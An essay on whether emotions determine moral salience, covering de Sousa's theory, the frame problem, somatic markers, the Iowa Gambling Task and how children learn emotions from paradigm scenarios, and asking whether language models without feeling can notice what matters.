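# Emotion and moral salience, and whether systems without feeling can notice what matters

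## What moral salience is and why something has to fix it

A morally relevant feature of a situation is salient when it stands out to the person facing it. Philosophers and psychologists treat this as a step that comes before weighing reasons, since a person has to notice that a colleague is in pain before she can ask what she owes him. Many of them think that this noticing depends largely on emotion. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave the idea its modern form in 1987, when he proposed that emotions control which features of a situation stand out and so give reasoning a starting point. He was writing about people, but his proposal raises the question of whether something that reasons without feeling can notice what matters. That question has become practical now that language models are used to read people's mail and draft their plans.

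Suppose someone gives an assistant forty messages about an office move and asks for a schedule. Nearly all of them are about practical matters, such as when the lift is free, which desks go first and who has the keys to the new building. In one, a colleague asking mainly about parking mentions that Ana, who now walks with a stick, has been carrying her own boxes. Nobody has asked about Ana, and a schedule that takes no account of her would still answer the request.

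The remark is morally relevant, meaning that it bears on what ought to be done. Somebody should carry those boxes, or at least ask Ana whether she wants help, even if every reader skims past the line. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, call morally relevant features "moral difference-makers" and point out that any perceptible feature could be one in the right context. The redness of a traffic light hardly ever matters morally, but it does when a driver has just hit a pedestrian.

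In *Virtue and Salience*, Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016) define a feature as salient to a person at a given time to the extent that it involuntarily draws her attention. Their example is a black-and-white picture of a fruit bowl in which one banana is bright yellow. Salience depends on who is looking. A reader whose father used a stick may stop at the line about Ana, while a removal contractor may stop at the number of filing cabinets. Salience is therefore distinct from relevance, since people can miss a relevant feature and be drawn to an irrelevant one, such as a message in capital letters about the coffee machine.

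Awareness is not enough for salience. Vance and Werner borrow a case from the philosopher Lawrence Blum in which John and Joan sit on a subway train near a standing woman with two full shopping bags. Both are aware of the woman, but only Joan is aware that she is uncomfortable. Noticing also doesn't determine what someone then judges or does. A reader may take in the line about Ana and judge, perhaps rightly, that she prefers to manage alone, or may judge that someone ought to help and then do nothing. If these are failures, they are failures of judgement or will that occur after noticing.

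### The frame problem

A technical problem in artificial intelligence research showed that noticing what matters needs its own explanation. A careful assistant could go through the forty messages and ask whether each one matters, but that procedure doesn't explain how the assistant would notice what matters.

The original frame problem arose in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal logic. Suppose a red object is in a house. One formula states that painting it blue makes it blue, and another that moving it to the garden puts it in the garden. If the object is painted and then moved, classical logic lets us conclude that it is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a "frame axiom" for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N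 of them, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties would need close to a hundred thousand obvious statements.

The remedy is a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because a default must give way to exceptions, and in classical logic adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians therefore built systems in which new premises can remove conclusions. It took them years, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* now describes the logical problem as more or less solved.

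A wider problem about relevance remains. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in a context. In the best-known illustration, from Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*, a robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has this fact stored, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the side-effects of its plans. This robot is still deducing them when the bomb goes off, having just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The next model identifies irrelevant implications so that it can ignore them, and it is still outside the room listing thousands of them when the bomb goes off.

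The last robot fails because checking everything for relevance is self-defeating, partly because there are too many checks to make. Forty messages would need only forty checks if a reader could judge each fact alone, but facts often matter jointly. Whoever plans the move doesn't have to do anything in particular just because Ana walks with a stick, or just because people are carrying their own boxes, but the two facts together mean that Ana may need help with hers. Forty items make 780 pairs and about a trillion possible combinations, even before counting what the reader already knows about stairs, sticks and pride.

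The other part of the trouble would remain even with a faster machine, because each check is itself a piece of reasoning that needs its own relevant facts. To see that the remark about Ana bears on the schedule, one must already have picked out what matters about walking sticks, and a rule for picking that out would need another rule for when to apply it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called this "a regress of contexts". As de Sousa put the paradox, it seems that people would have to examine everything to learn what they can ignore.

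Engineers have a workable reply, which Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy. The system updates only what an action directly changes. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard revises its record of the cup, but not of a spoon that may be inside. This is quick, but it would miss the remark about Ana, because the schedule does not directly involve her. McDermott added that people also miss consequences they could have derived, so nobody should demand a perfect filter. That is true, but as Jerry Fodor answered, there still has to be a limit on what to consider, and human fallibility does not explain where that limit falls.

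Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, gives examples of filters that let through too little or too much. In one anecdote he retells, a worker filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the vapour could not see how full it was, so he lit a cigarette lighter to look. The inference from vapour to explosion is easy, but the worker did not think of it. Seager also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The car's emergency braking had been disabled because it kept engaging without good reason, as it might for a plastic bag.

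Some philosophers object to calling the enlarged problem the frame problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, held that the term had come to cover a collection of only superficially related objections to computational models of mind. He may be right about the label, but the puzzle remains whatever it is called. Nobody can find what matters by reviewing everything, so something other than review has to determine what stands out.

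### Emotion, felt and functional

De Sousa's candidate is emotion, which has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) divides a hiker's fear on meeting a grizzly bear into an evaluation of the bear as dangerous, a racing heart, an unpleasant feeling, a facial expression, a tendency to flee, and a narrowing of attention. Theorists disagree about which of these parts are essential. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable definition of emotions as temporary central states that cause coordinated changes in experience, thought, behaviour and body, and that arise when an individual appraises something as relevant to its goals or needs. Moods last longer, are usually weaker, and have no particular trigger. Affect is the broader term for felt states with a positive or negative character, including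 emotions and moods.

Feeling is only one component of the hiker's emotion, and we can define emotion without it. Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, draws a comparison with the word "memory". Remembering a holiday is an experience, but when people speak of a laptop's memory, they mean only that it stores information for later use. Likewise, a functional emotion is an internal state that plays some of the causal roles of an emotion, whether or not anything is felt. Biologists find the notion useful because they can test for it. Bumble bees that have just had a drop of rich sugar solution respond more "optimistically" to ambiguous signals and recover faster from a simulated attack. Researchers can study the state behind this without knowing whether a bee enjoys the sugar. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, takes this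 approach to animals in general, but warns that setting aside the question of experience is not the same as denying that animals have it.

An affectless system, one that feels nothing, might still have functional emotions. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, the components of emotion often act in concert but can also operate partly independently, so a system's priorities might change without any feeling. Vance and Werner make a similar distinction between functional salience, which is what a system prioritises for processing and action, and phenomenal salience, which is how a thing appears to someone consciously attending to it. A system with no experience at all can have only functional salience. In the office move, functional salience matters because it determines whether the remark about Ana changes the schedule.

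When people talk about systems without feeling today, most have language models in mind, though not everyone agrees that these models feel nothing. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on a vast body of mostly human writing to predict how a text continues. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that representing people's emotions probably helps with this, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every case, so in the cases they leave out, the model draws on what it learned from human writing.

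These models also use numbers misleadingly called "attention weights". When a standard model processes a word, it gives that word and each word before it a weight between zero and one. The weights add up to one and set how much information from each position goes into the model's updated representation of the current word. William James, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, wrote that attention "implies withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". A set of weights involves no such withdrawal by the model as a whole, because every layer computes many sets side by side. A word that gets almost no weight in one set may get nearly all of it in another, so a large weight on the comma after Ana's name would not make the comma salient.

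Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ascribe functional emotions to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 because internal representations of emotion concepts influence its behaviour. They do not claim that it feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, still object that a real emotion reorganises processing by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, whereas Claude's computation has the same structure every time. They are right to ask for evidence of such changes. But attention weights can differ with every input even when the structure is fixed, so the architecture alone does not settle whether emotion-like states alter what a model prioritises. That has to be measured.

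The classic arguments about relevance concerned machines that store facts as sentences and reason over them by rule. Language models do not work that way, and they often pick out what is relevant in ordinary text with ease. This leaves open what fixes salience for them.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that emotions determine moral salience may be about how human attention works, what anyone needs in order to find what matters, or what moral salience is.

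On the causal reading, emotions direct human attention. Someone stops at the line about Ana because they feel a pang of concern, and would otherwise have read on. Psychology can test this. Adolphs counts effects on attention among the well-known effects of emotion, though particular effects are less secure. *Not feeling it*, which reports two high-powered web experiments, found no robust evidence that emotional states change how broadly people attend. Even if the causal reading is true, it implies little about a system without feeling. Concern may be how people notice the line about Ana, while another system might notice it some other way or not at all.

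The epistemic reading is more demanding, holding that one cannot reliably find what matters without emotions. If this claim covers only human beings, it implies nothing about machines. But if it covers every reasoner, a system without emotions working through the forty messages should tend to miss Ana, or find her only because it learned from the writing of people whose emotions had already picked out such things. Success on familiar cases would therefore not refute the reading, but success where human writing offers no guidance would count heavily against it, unless "emotions" includes functional ones, since the system might then have the emotions it needs.

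Philosophers also disagree about whether emotions are equipped for this task. *What attentional moral perception cannot do but emotions can* argues that directing attention well is not enough to put people in a position to know moral truths, and that they also need a capacity for becoming aware of moral properties. *Seeing Wrongness* (2024) argues that an account of moral attention must also explain what drives the attention. Emotion is an obvious candidate for both roles, but Vazard contends that tracking what is salient is not a function of emotions. If that is right, concern may still lead people to Ana, but there is less reason to expect it to do so reliably.

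On the constitutive reading, to be morally salient is to be what fitting emotion would pick out. An emotion fits when its object has the property the emotion ascribes to it. Fear ascribes danger, so it fits a grizzly but not a harmless moth. On this reading, the line about Ana is morally salient because fitting concern would settle on it, even if every reader skims past it. This changes the sense of "salient" from what draws attention to what merits it. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell, who use the word in the first, psychological sense, see no basis for speaking of salience apart from what particular minds find salient. One model for the constitutive view is John McDowell's account of value. As Vance and Werner summarise it, values are like colours, which are real but in some sense dependent on human responses.

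An obvious objection is that the emotion seems unnecessary to explain what deserves notice. Concern is surely fitting here because Ana is struggling with heavy boxes and somebody could help, and those facts seem to deserve notice whether or not anyone can feel concern. A defender may reply that only creatures capable of concern would see what Ana's struggle has in common with a friend's silence or a child's limp, and that the grouping would look arbitrary to anyone else.

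Even if the constitutive reading is true, a system without feeling could notice what matters. A colour-blind electrician can use an instrument to sort red wires from green ones correctly, even though the standard for correctness depends on other people's eyesight. In the same way, the system could single out the remark about Ana every time. However, it could not discover anything morally salient that no fitting emotion would respond to, because on this reading no such thing exists. The causal and epistemic readings leave open the possibility of such a discovery.

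## How emotions narrow what a person considers

De Sousa set out his proposal in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). He argued that even a reasoner with flawless logic, sound habits of induction and more knowledge than any encyclopaedia holds would still have to find the small part of that knowledge relevant to the occasion. "No logic determines salience", he wrote. She could draw a potentially infinite number of conclusions, and she can use logic to work out which of them follow from what she knows, but not which are worth drawing.

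Emotion is supposed to fill that gap. While it lasts, an emotion restricts the information a person takes into account, the inferences she draws and the options she seriously considers. Someone who reads the forty messages with a pang of concern for Ana may think about stairs, heavy boxes and who is free to help, without ever considering the resale value of the filing cabinets, even to dismiss it.

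De Sousa's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the effect with Othello. Iago directs Othello's attention, suggests questions and hints at conclusions without stating them. Once Othello is jealous, he finds his wife's friendship with Cassio and a lost handkerchief damning, though the same evidence would not have made him think of infidelity before. De Sousa compares this to chairing a committee, since whoever chooses the questions has much influence over the answers. The example also shows that this narrowing can mislead, because Othello's jealousy brings him to a false conclusion.

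In an interview with the philosopher Carolyn Price, also called *The Rationality of Emotion* (2018), de Sousa explained why the short list can be a good one. He said that emotions direct attention to the factors that people have "learned" are most likely to be relevant, partly over a lifetime and partly over the evolution of the species. Someone who relies on an emotion is therefore in effect assuming that the present resembles the past.

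### Encapsulation

De Sousa also proposed a mechanism, writing that emotions "temporarily mimic the information encapsulation of perception". The idea of encapsulation comes from Fodor, who argued in 1983 that much of the mind consists of specialised systems that work quickly, automatically and in isolation. A system is informationally encapsulated to the extent that its output is unaffected by information stored elsewhere in the mind, including the person's beliefs and desires.

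The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but one has ordinary arrowheads, with fins that fold back over the line, and the other has fins that spread outwards. The line with arrowheads looks shorter. It still looks shorter after a person measures both lines with a ruler, because the part of the visual system that estimates length doesn't use the measurement.

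Fear can be just as persistent. A woman may judge that her neighbour's dog Fido is harmless and still fear him. Such a response can be learned, as in Seager's example of a pilot who feels instant terror at a red light on the instrument panel. For de Sousa's purposes, the response only has to end up working like perception, however the pilot acquired it.

Fodor thought that encapsulated systems escape the frame problem because they have so little information to search. In *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, Majeed argues that this explanation does not extend to emotion, although de Sousa can be read as extending it. Encapsulation shuts out background knowledge, but it does not reduce what comes in through the senses or mark any of it as more important than the rest. For example, encapsulation can explain why the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still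 look unequal after someone measures them, but not why that person was looking at the lines instead of the wallpaper.

Majeed attributes salience to two features of emotions that are more ordinary than encapsulation. Emotions feel good or bad, and because of this they present their objects as good or bad. People's attention is drawn to those objects, and they neglect the rest. This can happen whether or not the emotion is encapsulated. Suppose a man reads in the morning paper that a dog on his street has bitten a child, and that evening he notices the dog at once. His fear is not encapsulated, because it depends on a belief, but it still makes the dog stand out.

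Encapsulation adds speed, but Majeed thinks few situations demand it. The extra speed helps someone jump out of the way of a car. Dennett's robot, by contrast, would need to recall possible escape routes and the fact that bombs are hard to defuse, and it might do so in time. Encapsulation also reduces the amount of processing needed, though the reduction may be small, since beliefs can influence how people see and feel without anyone stopping to consider them.

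More importantly, emotions are protected from being overridden by a person's convictions. Majeed imagines an aesthete who believes that the good life consists in appreciating beauty wherever one can. She is walking alone down a dark alley, where a streetlamp casts a yellow reflection on the wet pavement, when she hears an unfamiliar noise. If her convictions could influence her fear, they might keep her attention on the pavement. Because they cannot, she attends to the noise. The same protection makes some emotions harmful. A man who learned growing up to react jealously to the faintest hint of infidelity may see that his jealousy is ruining his relationships and still be unable to stop.

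De Sousa can accept the correction with little change to his view. He can still hold that emotions create salience while giving up the idea that encapsulation does. In the interview he described the analogy between emotion and perception as metaphorical, and added that analogies don't really explain anything.

### Emotion as a limit on search

The philosopher Dylan Evans kept de Sousa's central idea but dropped the frame problem, which he considered a red herring. His "search hypothesis" concerns the narrower problem of knowing when to stop listing the possible consequences of an action.

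Evans borrows a picture from early AI research, in which solving a problem means exploring a tree. The first branches are the available actions, the next are their consequences, and so on. With ten branches at every point, the tree has a million endpoints six levels down. If something removes eight of the ten at each point, only 64 remain. A reasoner needs a search strategy to decide which branch to explore first and a test to decide when a result is good enough to stop. Evans holds that emotions supply the right strategy and test for each kind of problem.

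The test is easy to imagine. If the thought of a consequence feels bad enough, the person abandons that branch, and if it feels good enough, she settles on it. The strategy is harder to imagine. In *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, Ransom notes that Evans does not say how emotions would determine which branch to explore first, and suggests on his behalf that the person start with the option that arouses the strongest feeling. But considering an option's consequences is already exploring the branch, so she would have to feel something about the option before doing that. The rule therefore works only where earlier experience has attached a feeling to the option itself.

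Hanoch (2005), in *One theory to fit them all*, accepts the basic outline but doubts that a single search theory is adequate. The doubt is reasonable, since fear often cuts a search short while curiosity prolongs one, and it isn't clear that one account of pruning covers both. Hanoch also asks whether Evans should have called his proposal the search hypothesis of *feeling*. The change of name would matter a good deal for affectless systems. A system with merely functional emotions lacks the mechanism if the felt quality does the pruning, but it may have all it needs if any internal state that raises or lowers the priority of a branch is enough.

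### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

The main early evidence that losing emotion impairs decision-making comes from patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described them in *Descartes' Error* (1994). They could still work out how to reach a goal, and many of their other abilities were intact, but they made strikingly poor decisions about their own lives or could not decide at all.

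Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. When an option turns out badly, the unpleasant bodily feeling that follows becomes linked to the thought of that option. The next time a person thinks of the option, the feeling returns before any explicit reasoning, and the person tends to drop the option. Pleasant feelings attract people to options in the same way. On this hypothesis, the patients can no longer revive these feelings, so they have to reason through options that other people never seriously consider.

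In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published the Iowa Gambling Task, which they built to reproduce the difficulty in a laboratory. A player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carry penalties. The penalties over ten cards total $1,250 in A or B and $250 in C or D, so ten cards from a high-paying deck lose $250 overall, while ten from a low-paying deck gain $250. Nobody tells the player this. Healthy players tend to sample all four decks and then move towards C and D, whereas the patients kept returning to A and B.

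In 1997 the same group measured how much ten healthy players and six patients sweated during the game. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say that anything was wrong with it. The patients did not sweat in anticipation. Three patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly, while three healthy players chose well without ever fully working it out. This looked like strong evidence that feeling can guide choice before knowledge does.

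Later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so they may have been acting on that knowledge. In the original task the bad decks pay well at first, so a player has to form a preference and then reverse it. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. These patients may have done badly on the original task more because they struggled to reverse a preference than because they missed a warning.

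Even on Damasio's interpretation, the gambling task bears on only part of de Sousa's hypothesis. Ransom, drawing on work by Stefan Linquist and Jordan Bartol, distinguishes several points at which somatic markers might act. They might make a person aware that there is a decision to make, sustain her attention while she generates options, highlight what is relevant, help her rank the options or move her to act. In the gambling task, the player chooses among four decks already in front of her. The task can therefore show that someone ranks options badly, but it reveals little about how people narrow an open-ended range of possibilities to a few options.

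The patients also give reasonable solutions to moral, social and practical problems in the laboratory. Ransom concludes that people do not need somatic markers for such tasks, and that emotions matter mainly in decisions that directly involve the person deciding. This counts against the epistemic reading, which holds that nobody reliably finds what matters without emotion. It does not refute that reading, because whoever wrote each problem had already chosen which facts to include. A patient who gives sensible advice about a woman with a stick and heavy boxes might still have overlooked her if her case had been one of forty messages.

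### Which context?

Ransom's main argument relies on Wheeler's distinction between two kinds of relevance problem. A person has to find the actions and consequences worth considering within a context, and she also has to recognise which context she is in. Ransom compares her to a student who has memorised many formulas but must still see that a situation calls for mathematics, and which formula to use. Having no milk at home matters to someone in a supermarket with money, but it stops mattering if an earthquake starts.

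Ransom thinks emotions help with the first task but not with the second. What a person feels about a thing usually depends on the context. A knife is useful when she is making supper and frightening in an attacker's hand. Darwin observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor beards are disgusting by themselves. It seems she must recognise the situation before she can have the appropriate feeling, so the feeling can't be what enables her to recognise it.

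Ransom considers the objection that fear appears to need no prior grasp of context, since a rabbit that sees a hawk diving runs, whatever it was doing before. Ransom replies that few things are so uniformly bad for human beings, and that a reflex is a poor model of flexible intelligence. A human example is only slightly more promising for the objection. Silenzi (2026), in *The frame problem in cognition, emotions, and decision-making*, repeats an example in which a diner is reading a menu when an alarm sounds and smoke appears through a window. Fear might well pull the diner out of one context and into another, but smoke from the restaurant's own barbecue should not, and the diner has to be able to tell the difference.

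Emotions are not enough to narrow a person's options within a context either. Commuting by private helicopter is not an option for most people because of its cost, not because of how they feel about it. People feel little about many decisions, even when they care about the outcome. They also buy tickets to horror films that will frighten them and turn down cigarettes they would enjoy. Ransom ends up treating emotions as one rule of thumb among many. Barth (2024), in *Is There a Place for Emotions in Solutions to the Frame Problem?*, goes further, concluding that no context-dependent feature, emotions included, can play a non-trivial role in a solution.

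Silenzi's verdict is less severe, accepting that emotions cut down information quickly enough for a person to act but questioning whether they discard the right information. Silenzi reports Daniel Dohrn's challenge that, if emotions merely settle what reason leaves open, a random process might do as well. Silenzi also cites Markus Wild's observation that people can narrow their options by tossing a coin, asking a friend or following a maxim such as "better safe than sorry". Silenzi may even be too generous about speed, since a worried person can spend a long time going over the same decision.

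Catherine Elgin and Christopher Hookway have tried to show that emotions also stop the regress of rules for applying rules. On Elgin's account, when an emotion makes something salient, the person does not ask what justified her in attending to it. Hookway adds that it can be rational to rely on such responses even when nobody can state the reasons for them. This explains why people are not paralysed by the regress, but not why they so often stop in the right place, since emotion can also make them stop in the wrong one, as it did Othello.

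### The charge of circularity

The objection behind these disputes is that if an emotion needs a trigger, something other than that emotion must first select the trigger. Concern for Ana, for example, can't be what first picks out the line about her, because a reader who had not registered the line would have nothing to be concerned about.

A response can depend on context without the person first identifying the context. Seager describes an illusion in which two squares on a board are the same shade of grey, but the one in shadow looks lighter. The visual system responds to the square and its surroundings together, without the person first identifying the shadow and then applying a rule about shadows. Disgust at soup in a beard may similarly be a single response to the combination. If so, Barth's principle is too strong, and Ransom's argument needs the further premise that emotional responses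 can't take in enough of a situation at once. That premise is somewhat plausible, because the surroundings that affect how light a square looks are all in view, whereas almost anything a person knows might be relevant to whether a knife is a threat.

Learning is another part of the answer. The pilot learned in training years ago that a red light is worth attending to, so there is no need to work it out in mid-flight. Majeed argues more generally that biology and culture both favour emotional biases that succeed reasonably often. What to attend to has then already been selected by the time the emotion occurs, which removes the circularity.

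A person can feel an emotion before she fully understands what matters. A reader may take in little more than the words "stick" and "boxes" and feel slightly uneasy. Because of that unease, she rereads the sentence, sees what is wrong, and feels something more definite. She noticed the words before she felt anything, and the emotion then determined whether she looked at them more closely.

These replies save the hypothesis by making it more modest. Something has to register the stick before anyone feels concern, and the argument doesn't require that first step to involve feeling. The replies also imply that how well an emotion selects what to consider depends on the past experience that shaped it. If the pilot moves to an aircraft where a red light only means that the galley door is open, the light will frighten him just as much, and he will start looking for a fire.

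## How people learn which situations call for which emotion

The pilot learned to fear a red light in training, but most people have no training in jealousy or gratitude. De Sousa argued that they learn emotions from typical situations, which he called paradigm scenarios. A paradigm scenario combines a type of situation, including the people, things or events that the emotion is usually about, with a set of normal responses to it. In a simple scenario for fear, a large dog runs at a small child, who cries and clings to an adult. De Sousa wrote that the normality of a response is "first a biological matter and then very quickly becomes a cultural one". Babies cry without being taught, but whether a ten-year-old boy may still cry at a dog depends on where he grows up. Riquelme and Munita quote de Sousa's definition in *Mediated Reading of Children's Literature as Paradigmatic Scenario to Develop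 Emotional Competence* and compare the responses to a script that children practise with their parents.

According to de Sousa, the first scenarios come from a small child's daily life. Stories, art and the surrounding culture then reinforce them, and in societies with writing, literature later adds to and refines them. He meant this to explain how people learn the vocabulary of emotion. A child learns what "jealous" means by learning which scenes the word belongs to. In a chapter of *Thinking about Feeling* (2004), he added that these scenes give complex emotions a narrative structure. Most complex emotions prescribe no particular action, so a jealous man, for example, may spy, sulk or leave.

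### Learning to recognise a betrayal

Suppose five-year-old Nell is looking forward to a trip to the zoo, but it rains. She cries, and her father says that it is disappointing and that they will go next week. The situation is a hope and an event that ends it, and the normal response is to be sad for a while and then make another plan.

A year later, Nell tells her friend Ruth that she still sleeps with the light on, and Ruth promises not to tell anyone. The next day the other children tease Nell about it. At first she may feel only that something bad has happened, as it did when it rained. But her father asks whether Ruth had promised, and when Nell says yes, he is indignant. Ruth's mother makes Ruth apologise. Nell can now see that this differs from the rained-off trip because Ruth knew Nell trusted her and broke that trust anyway. She also learns how people expect her to respond, such as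 by being angry with Ruth and keeping her next secret to herself.

Stories give Nell examples she has not lived through. In *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, Edmund goes over to the White Witch, who has promised him sweets and a crown, and tells her where to find his brother and sisters. From this Nell can learn that a betrayal need not involve a secret, and that a person who betrays others may be forgiven, as Edmund is. Years later she may read *King Lear*, in which the king treats Cordelia's refusal to flatter him as a betrayal and trusts the two daughters who go on to betray him. By then she is old enough to see that people can feel betrayed by someone who has not betrayed them.

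Riquelme and Munita recommend that adults read with children and talk about why the characters feel as they do, what they intended and what happened as a result. A child who can tell fiction from reality can explore a frightening or shameful scene this way without living through it. Riquelme and Munita give theoretical reasons to expect a benefit but don't measure it.

An old experiment suggests that a child needs more than a strong reaction to have a sense of justice. Around 1800 the French doctor Jean Itard began educating a boy who had been found living wild in the woods of Aveyron and who never learned much language. To test whether the boy had acquired a moral sense, Itard punished him for doing something right. The boy usually took punishment meekly, but this time he reacted with what looked like rage, and Itard concluded that he felt the injustice. De Sousa (2001), in *Moral Emotions*,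 grants that the boy had learned to make some distinction, but asks whether he would have been outraged by an offence against somebody else, or by an unfair decision in his own favour. He also doubts that a reaction amounts to a sense of justice without a network of related thoughts, values and reasons. Similarly, Nell's anger can't be about a betrayal unless she has some grasp of promises and of what Ruth knew.

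### Evidence from children

Babies look to adults for the right response before they can talk. In 1985 the psychologist James Sorce and colleagues tested this on a "visual cliff", a glass-topped table with an apparent drop beneath the glass. The drop was about 30 centimetres, shallow enough to leave one-year-olds unsure whether to cross. Each mother waited on the far side and held a particular facial expression when her baby hesitated and looked up. Of the 19 babies who saw a happy face, 14 crossed, while none of the 17 who saw a fearful face did. When there was no drop, few babies looked to their mothers, and those who looked and saw a fearful face hesitated but crossed.

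An adult's expression can therefore determine how a child interprets an unclear situation, although it has less influence when the situation is clear. De Sousa's account depends on this sort of exchange at the start of learning. However, the experiment tested babies' immediate responses, so it does not show whether one fearful look leaves a lasting tendency to notice drops.

The later part of the sequence is harder to observe. In *Charting the development of emotion comprehension and abstraction from childhood to adulthood* (2019), Nook, Stavish and colleagues asked 196 people aged 4 to 25 to define emotion words such as "angry", "jealous" and "proud", and analysed their answers for 24 words. Participants earned full marks for a general definition, a synonym, or a situation that would produce only that emotion, such as "I felt sad when my pet died". Explaining anger by describing a sister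 getting something the participant wanted earned half marks, because that situation could equally produce jealousy.

Knowledge of the emotion words rose through childhood and levelled off at about age 11. Coders who did not know participants' ages also rated how abstract each fully correct definition was. A concrete definition of anger might mention another driver cutting in, while an abstract one might be that people get angry when something blocks their goals. Abstractness kept rising until about age 18, with a margin of error of roughly a year and a half. Over the same years, participants relied less and less on example situations.

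This is roughly what one would expect if children learn emotions from particular scenes and only later work out what the scenes have in common. Nook and colleagues suggest that wider experience also contributes, since someone who has never given a speech may not realise that an audience can be as frightening as a dark wood. But they compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, and older participants are better at abstract thinking in general. Defining an emotion is also different from noticing what it responds to, so a teenager who can define jealousy may still fail to see that her best friend is jealous of her.

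### Seeing one situation as another

At thirty, Nell learns that a close colleague has applied for a job she wanted. If she sees this as a repeat of Ruth and the secret, she will remember that her colleague said nothing about it at lunch on Tuesday, and the silence will look deliberate. It may not occur to her that the employer had asked applicants to be discreet, or that she had never mentioned wanting the job. If she sees it instead as another rained-off trip, she will start thinking about the next vacancy and have no reason to go back over Tuesday's lunch.

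Which scenario a person applies depends partly on their history. In *Are Our Emotions True Cognitions?*, Dąbrowski and de Sousa (2015) discuss what de Sousa calls an "emotional idiolect", by analogy with one speaker's personal version of a language. People form their own repertoires of emotions from common human capacities fairly early in life, and use those repertoires to interpret later episodes.

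De Sousa does not explain how a person recognises that a new situation resembles an old one. Any two situations are alike in countless ways. Ruth and the colleague may both have broken a trust, but they may also both have red hair. A scenario can guide Nell's attention only if she responds to the resemblances that matter, so part of the relevance problem remains. Her upbringing helps somewhat, because her father asked about the promise and not about Ruth's hair. But that taught her which resemblances count in familiar cases, and a new case may differ in a way nobody pointed out. In de Sousa and Price's 2018 interview, de Sousa said that much remains to be done to understand how the brain registers similarity between situations. He also called the idea of paradigm scenarios underdeveloped and not especially original, since it goes back to Freud if not to Aristotle.

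### When an emotion fits

Nell's feeling fits if her colleague did betray her. In *Thinking about Feeling*, de Sousa calls a fear "satisfied" if what the person fears exists or is the case, and "successful" if what they fear is dangerous. A child's fear of monsters is not satisfied, because there are none, but it may be successful, because monsters would be dangerous. Fear of a harmless spider is satisfied, because the spider exists, but not successful. By "emotional truth" he means only success.

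The philosopher Mikko Salmela objected that it would be more natural to call an emotion true only if it is both satisfied and successful. De Sousa kept his own usage, telling Price that he thought fittingness was more important to assess. But Salmela's standard seems more useful for someone who relies on emotions to find out what matters, because the child's fear may be successful and still direct attention to an empty space under the bed.

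De Sousa also proposed in 1987 that an emotion is irrational when someone sees a situation in terms of a script that it does not objectively resemble. Nell makes this mistake if her colleague owed her no warning. But an emotion can match its scenario closely and still be one that people would be better off without. De Sousa's example is murderous jealousy, which may have an evolutionary explanation, begin in the jealous man's infancy, and be approved by a society that excuses crimes of passion. In *Moral Emotions* he argues that none of this shows that jealousy is good to have or that anyone should tolerate it.

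### How people correct their patterns

People can correct an emotion by describing the situation differently. De Sousa (2022), in *What Philosophy Contributes to Emotion Science*, compares this to a puzzle drawing of a few lines and circles that makes no sense until the viewer reads that it shows a cyclist in a Mexican hat from above. He calls the change "re-gestalting" and thinks argument can also produce it. Epicurus, for example, argued that death is nothing to fear, because it is not present while we exist, and we no longer exist once it is. Someone persuaded by this may come to see death differently and feel relief. De Sousa admits that not everybody does, and that the argument is easy to criticize.

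Redescribing a situation can also hide part of it. De Sousa mentions flight attendants who were trained to see drunk and angry passengers as babies having a tantrum. This may well make the attendants patient instead of angry, but an attendant who sees a passenger as a baby is less likely to ask whether the passenger has a legitimate complaint.

Another way is to consider a second scenario. One reader of the forty messages sees Ana as someone too proud to ask for help, and wants to offer it. Another remembers a grandfather who hated people fussing over his walking stick, and winces at the thought of a public offer. A reader who knows both scenarios may ask Ana quietly. In a note to *The rationality of emotions* (1979), de Sousa proposed a principle for such cases: "Let your emotions be appropriate to the widest possible range of available scenarios." He added that working out what this means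 in general would be enormously complicated.

By 2001 he had developed the idea into a position he called axiological holism, from the Greek word for worth. He argued that people can correct an emotion only by considering the situation from other points of view and comparing the emotion with their other emotional responses, just as they correct a misleading glimpse by looking again, using their other senses and reasoning about the results. They have no emotion-free view of value to check the emotion against.

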